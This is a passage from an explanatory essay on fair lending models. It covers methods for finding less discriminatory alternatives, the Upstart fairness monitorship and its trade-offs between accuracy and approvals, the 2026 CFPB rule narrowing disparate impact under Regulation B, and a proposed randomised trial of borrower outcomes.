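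The choice of wording matters even when the permitted loss is small. In the worked example, each point cut from the parity gap lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. Under the strict reading, the lender would change nothing and the gap would stay at 30 points. If it had to accept a 1% relative loss of accuracy, it would reduce the gap to about 22 points, and a 2% loss would bring it to 14.5.

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of people who work on fair lending, found that some companies develop thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Other companies search much less thoroughly, and participants blamed the variation partly on a lack of clear guidance from regulators.

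### Finding an alternative, and proving that it is one

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) turns the third step into an optimisation problem. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the linear classifier with the least disparity on a fixed dataset, subject to limits on both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. It uses mixed-integer programming, which can handle yes-or-no decisions exactly instead of approximating them with a smooth function. Separate limits on the two error rates suit lenders better than a limit on accuracy, because an alternative can't pass by replacing less costly errors with more costly ones.

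Laufer and colleagues object to any definition based only on results on existing data. Suppose a court has a lender's old records, which show who repaid, and a list of its recent applicants. Someone could propose a rule that approves exactly the people in the old records who repaid, and every recent applicant. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity among the recent applicants, but it would be useless for deciding whether to approve the next person who applies.

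No court would accept that rule, but a flexible model that has memorised its training data differs from it only in degree. Developers normally catch such models by testing them on data held back from training. In a lawsuit, no data is held back, because both sides have already seen the records. New data would help check only the approval rates, because repayment takes years to observe and the lender observes it only for people it approved.

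Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to judge how an alternative would probably perform, under a standard of reasonableness. Courts would consider, among other things, whether the alternative is much more complicated than the lender's model, since simpler models tend to generalize better to new people. This is sensible, but courts would then rely on expert opinion instead of a measurement, which gives an advantage to lenders with more money for experts.

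They also study whether a better model exists and whether anyone can find it. Group sizes and base rates limit the possible combinations of accuracy and disparity, but in most reasonable settings they leave room for a model with less disparity. On Adult, for example, a perfect classifier adjusted to parity would be about 93.5% accurate, so a lender whose model is 85% accurate can't justify its disparity by group sizes and base rates alone. The lender is limited by the information in its features.

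Finding the least discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Laufer and colleagues argue that this seldom matters in practice, because a firm only has to find an improvement. They generated random variants of a model and found some with less disparity on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance. A lender that has never tried this has little basis for claiming that its disparity was unavoidable.

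An outside auditor has a harder task because it may not have the lender's data or computing power. In 2025, Cen and colleagues proposed a method that relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training data. According to Wilms and Heitz, an auditor would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data the lender used to train it. The auditor could then compare the disputed model with many alternatives.

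Wilms and Heitz offer their threshold front as an outer limit for such audits. If a lender's model is close to that limit, no alternative can improve on it much. Being far from it is weaker evidence against the lender, because the limit includes rules that the lender may be forbidden to use, since they take each applicant's group into account.

### The dispute over Upstart's model

Upstart, a US company, runs a model that approves and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. Civil rights and borrower groups objected to its use of data about applicants' education, and in December 2020 the parties agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) is a rare account of a search for alternatives to a credit model in use.

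The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and looked for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90, a stricter test than the four-fifths rule. Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. The monitor then trained many versions of the model, varying the input columns and training settings. Two of these versions show the choice Upstart faced. The table's last three rows assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right.

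| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

The points are units of Upstart's own error measure, which covers both defaults and early repayments. The measure's details are confidential. Upstart would have earned more under either alternative because it receives a fee for each loan. Its partners would have borne the direct loss, and Upstart says they are very sensitive to accuracy and might take their money elsewhere.

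To decide how much extra error was acceptable, the monitor measured how much the existing model's average error would vary between validation samples and found a standard error of 10 points. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it deployed the model, so the monitor reasoned that an alternative within 10 points would probably serve the business as well. Model 2 met that threshold, but Model 4 did not. Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so nobody tested Model 2 on real applicants.

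Upstart rejected the 10-point rule and instead compares two models on the same validation samples, calculating the uncertainty of the difference between them. This paired comparison is the right way to test whether one model predicts worse than another. The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant but still too small to matter.

That reply is also right, but the standard error is an odd measure of what matters, because it shrinks as the lender collects more data. With 15 validation samples instead of five, the monitor's interval would have been closer to 5 points, a width the monitor considered too narrow. On the test sets discussed earlier, the rule would make a lender with German Credit's records give up as much as 2.5 points of accuracy, while a lender with Adult's would give up only 0.3, because the first lender knows less about its model.

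The monitor's other argument is more convincing because it bases the tolerance on the lender's own conduct and doesn't depend on the size of a test set. Some lenders rebuild a model only after its performance has fallen by more than 5% on a standard measure. A lender that accepts a loss of up to 5% in normal business can't easily claim that the same loss is intolerable when it would reduce a disparity.

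The monitor also compared two simplified models on later loans. The less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the original period but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets. This suggests that small differences shrink as conditions change. The evidence is limited because the monitor used data from after 2018 to decide which columns to drop, so the later loans were not entirely new to the model.

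The parties never agreed. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. Upstart also developed its own search method, based on adversarial debiasing, and planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart maintains that this method could bring substantial improvements, but the monitor did not check the claim.

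Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and testing will become "window-dressing". Developers have optimised the existing model for the measure used in the comparison, so a fairer model usually scores at least slightly worse. In the firm's experience, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common in real credit models, although it accepts that research has questioned whether the trade-off is inevitable. This is useful evidence from outside the public datasets, but the firm gives no figures for its other clients.

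### The law after the 2026 rule

The Upstart reports describe US law as regulators then understood it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out the details. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written from a critic's position, explains that Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977.

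On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removes liability for unintentional disparities from Regulation B. The agency now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover them. It describes the changes as clarifying what the statute requires, and they take effect on July 21, 2026, according to the agency summary reproduced in congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

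Outside housing, the rule removes lenders' main federal reason to search for alternatives, but it doesn't end the search. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, so mortgage lenders can still face such claims. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that states or consumer groups would sue over the change. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may also read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differently from the CFPB.

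The ban on disparate treatment remains, and it rules out the most accurate way to reach parity, which is to set a separate cut-off for each group. Disparate treatment includes explicitly taking a protected characteristic into account. Relman Colfax writes that, with limited exceptions, a lender may not use such a characteristic, or a close proxy for it, as a variable in a credit model. A separate cut-off for each race would almost certainly be unlawful for the same reason, because it uses race to decide who gets a loan. The threshold fronts of Cruz and Hardt, and of Wilms and Heitz, therefore consist largely of policies that a US lender can't adopt for race or sex.

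One exception was the special purpose credit program, which lets a lender design loans for a disadvantaged group. During the monitorship, Upstart proposed a program with lower rates for applicants chosen by neighbourhood, but the other parties declined to endorse it. The 2026 rule narrows this exception too. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that for-profit lenders may no longer define such programs by certain protected characteristics.

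Lenders can still adjust the inputs or the training, though it is not always obvious which adjustments are allowed. Upstart's model grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. To avoid penalising colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, Upstart rescaled those colleges' graduate incomes to have the same average as the other colleges'. A college that is 10% above the average for its own category then counts as 10% above average overall. The adjustment resembles a group-specific threshold, but it is based on the applicant's college rather than the applicant's race.

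The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the system and make human oversight possible. Lenders must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the system. The Act sets no maximum parity gap and no acceptable loss of accuracy, so a Pareto front could support a lender's assessment but couldn't establish whether the lender had complied. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

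### What happens to borrowers

Profit, approval ratios and legal tests don't measure whether the people who gain loans are better off. The Upstart monitor considered this, because a model that approves more people might approve more who can't repay. Among past borrowers, Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying defaulters at every level of risk. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who repaid. All three models overpredicted defaults among borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, so some of the extra approvals might turn out better than expected.

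These tests measure prediction on people who had already received loans, so they can't show what a loan does for someone the existing model would have refused. Fuster and colleagues also compared predictions, Kozodoi and colleagues calculated profits, and Blattner and Nelson simulated approvals with less noisy credit files. None of them followed borrowers after a lender moved from one point on a Pareto front to another. Liu, Dean and colleagues modeled later credit scores and found that such a move could help or harm a group, but their result depends on the gains and losses they assumed.

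A randomised trial could replace those assumptions with measurements. A lender would choose two models on its front, such as its most profitable one and one with half the gap. Neither would use a protected characteristic to score applicants. Most applicants would get the same decision from both models. For the rest, the lender would choose between the two decisions by lottery.

The lender would then use credit bureau records to follow everyone in the lottery, including those it refused, for two years. Blattner and Nelson have shown that this is practical, because most refused mortgage applicants had other debts on file. The main outcomes would be serious arrears on any account, the change in credit score and the cost of later borrowing. Income or savings would be better measures of welfare, but the lender would need surveys or tax records to track them.

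The analysis should separate people who gain a loan under the fairer model from those who lose one, so that any levelling down is visible. It should also report each group's average outcome.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of refused applicants fall into serious arrears within two years, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 23% among those who get the loan. The lender would need about 2,900 people on each side of the lottery. If the fairer model turns refusals into approvals for 2.5% of applicants, the lender would have to process about 235,000 applications to find them. That is fewer than the Home Credit dataset contains, but a separate estimate for each racial group would require several times as many.

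The result of a single trial would apply only to one lender, one kind of loan and one part of the Pareto front. A personal loan that pays off more expensive debts may help people whom a second car loan would harm. Even so, the trial would measure the effect on applicants whose loan decisions change, which the existing fronts do not.
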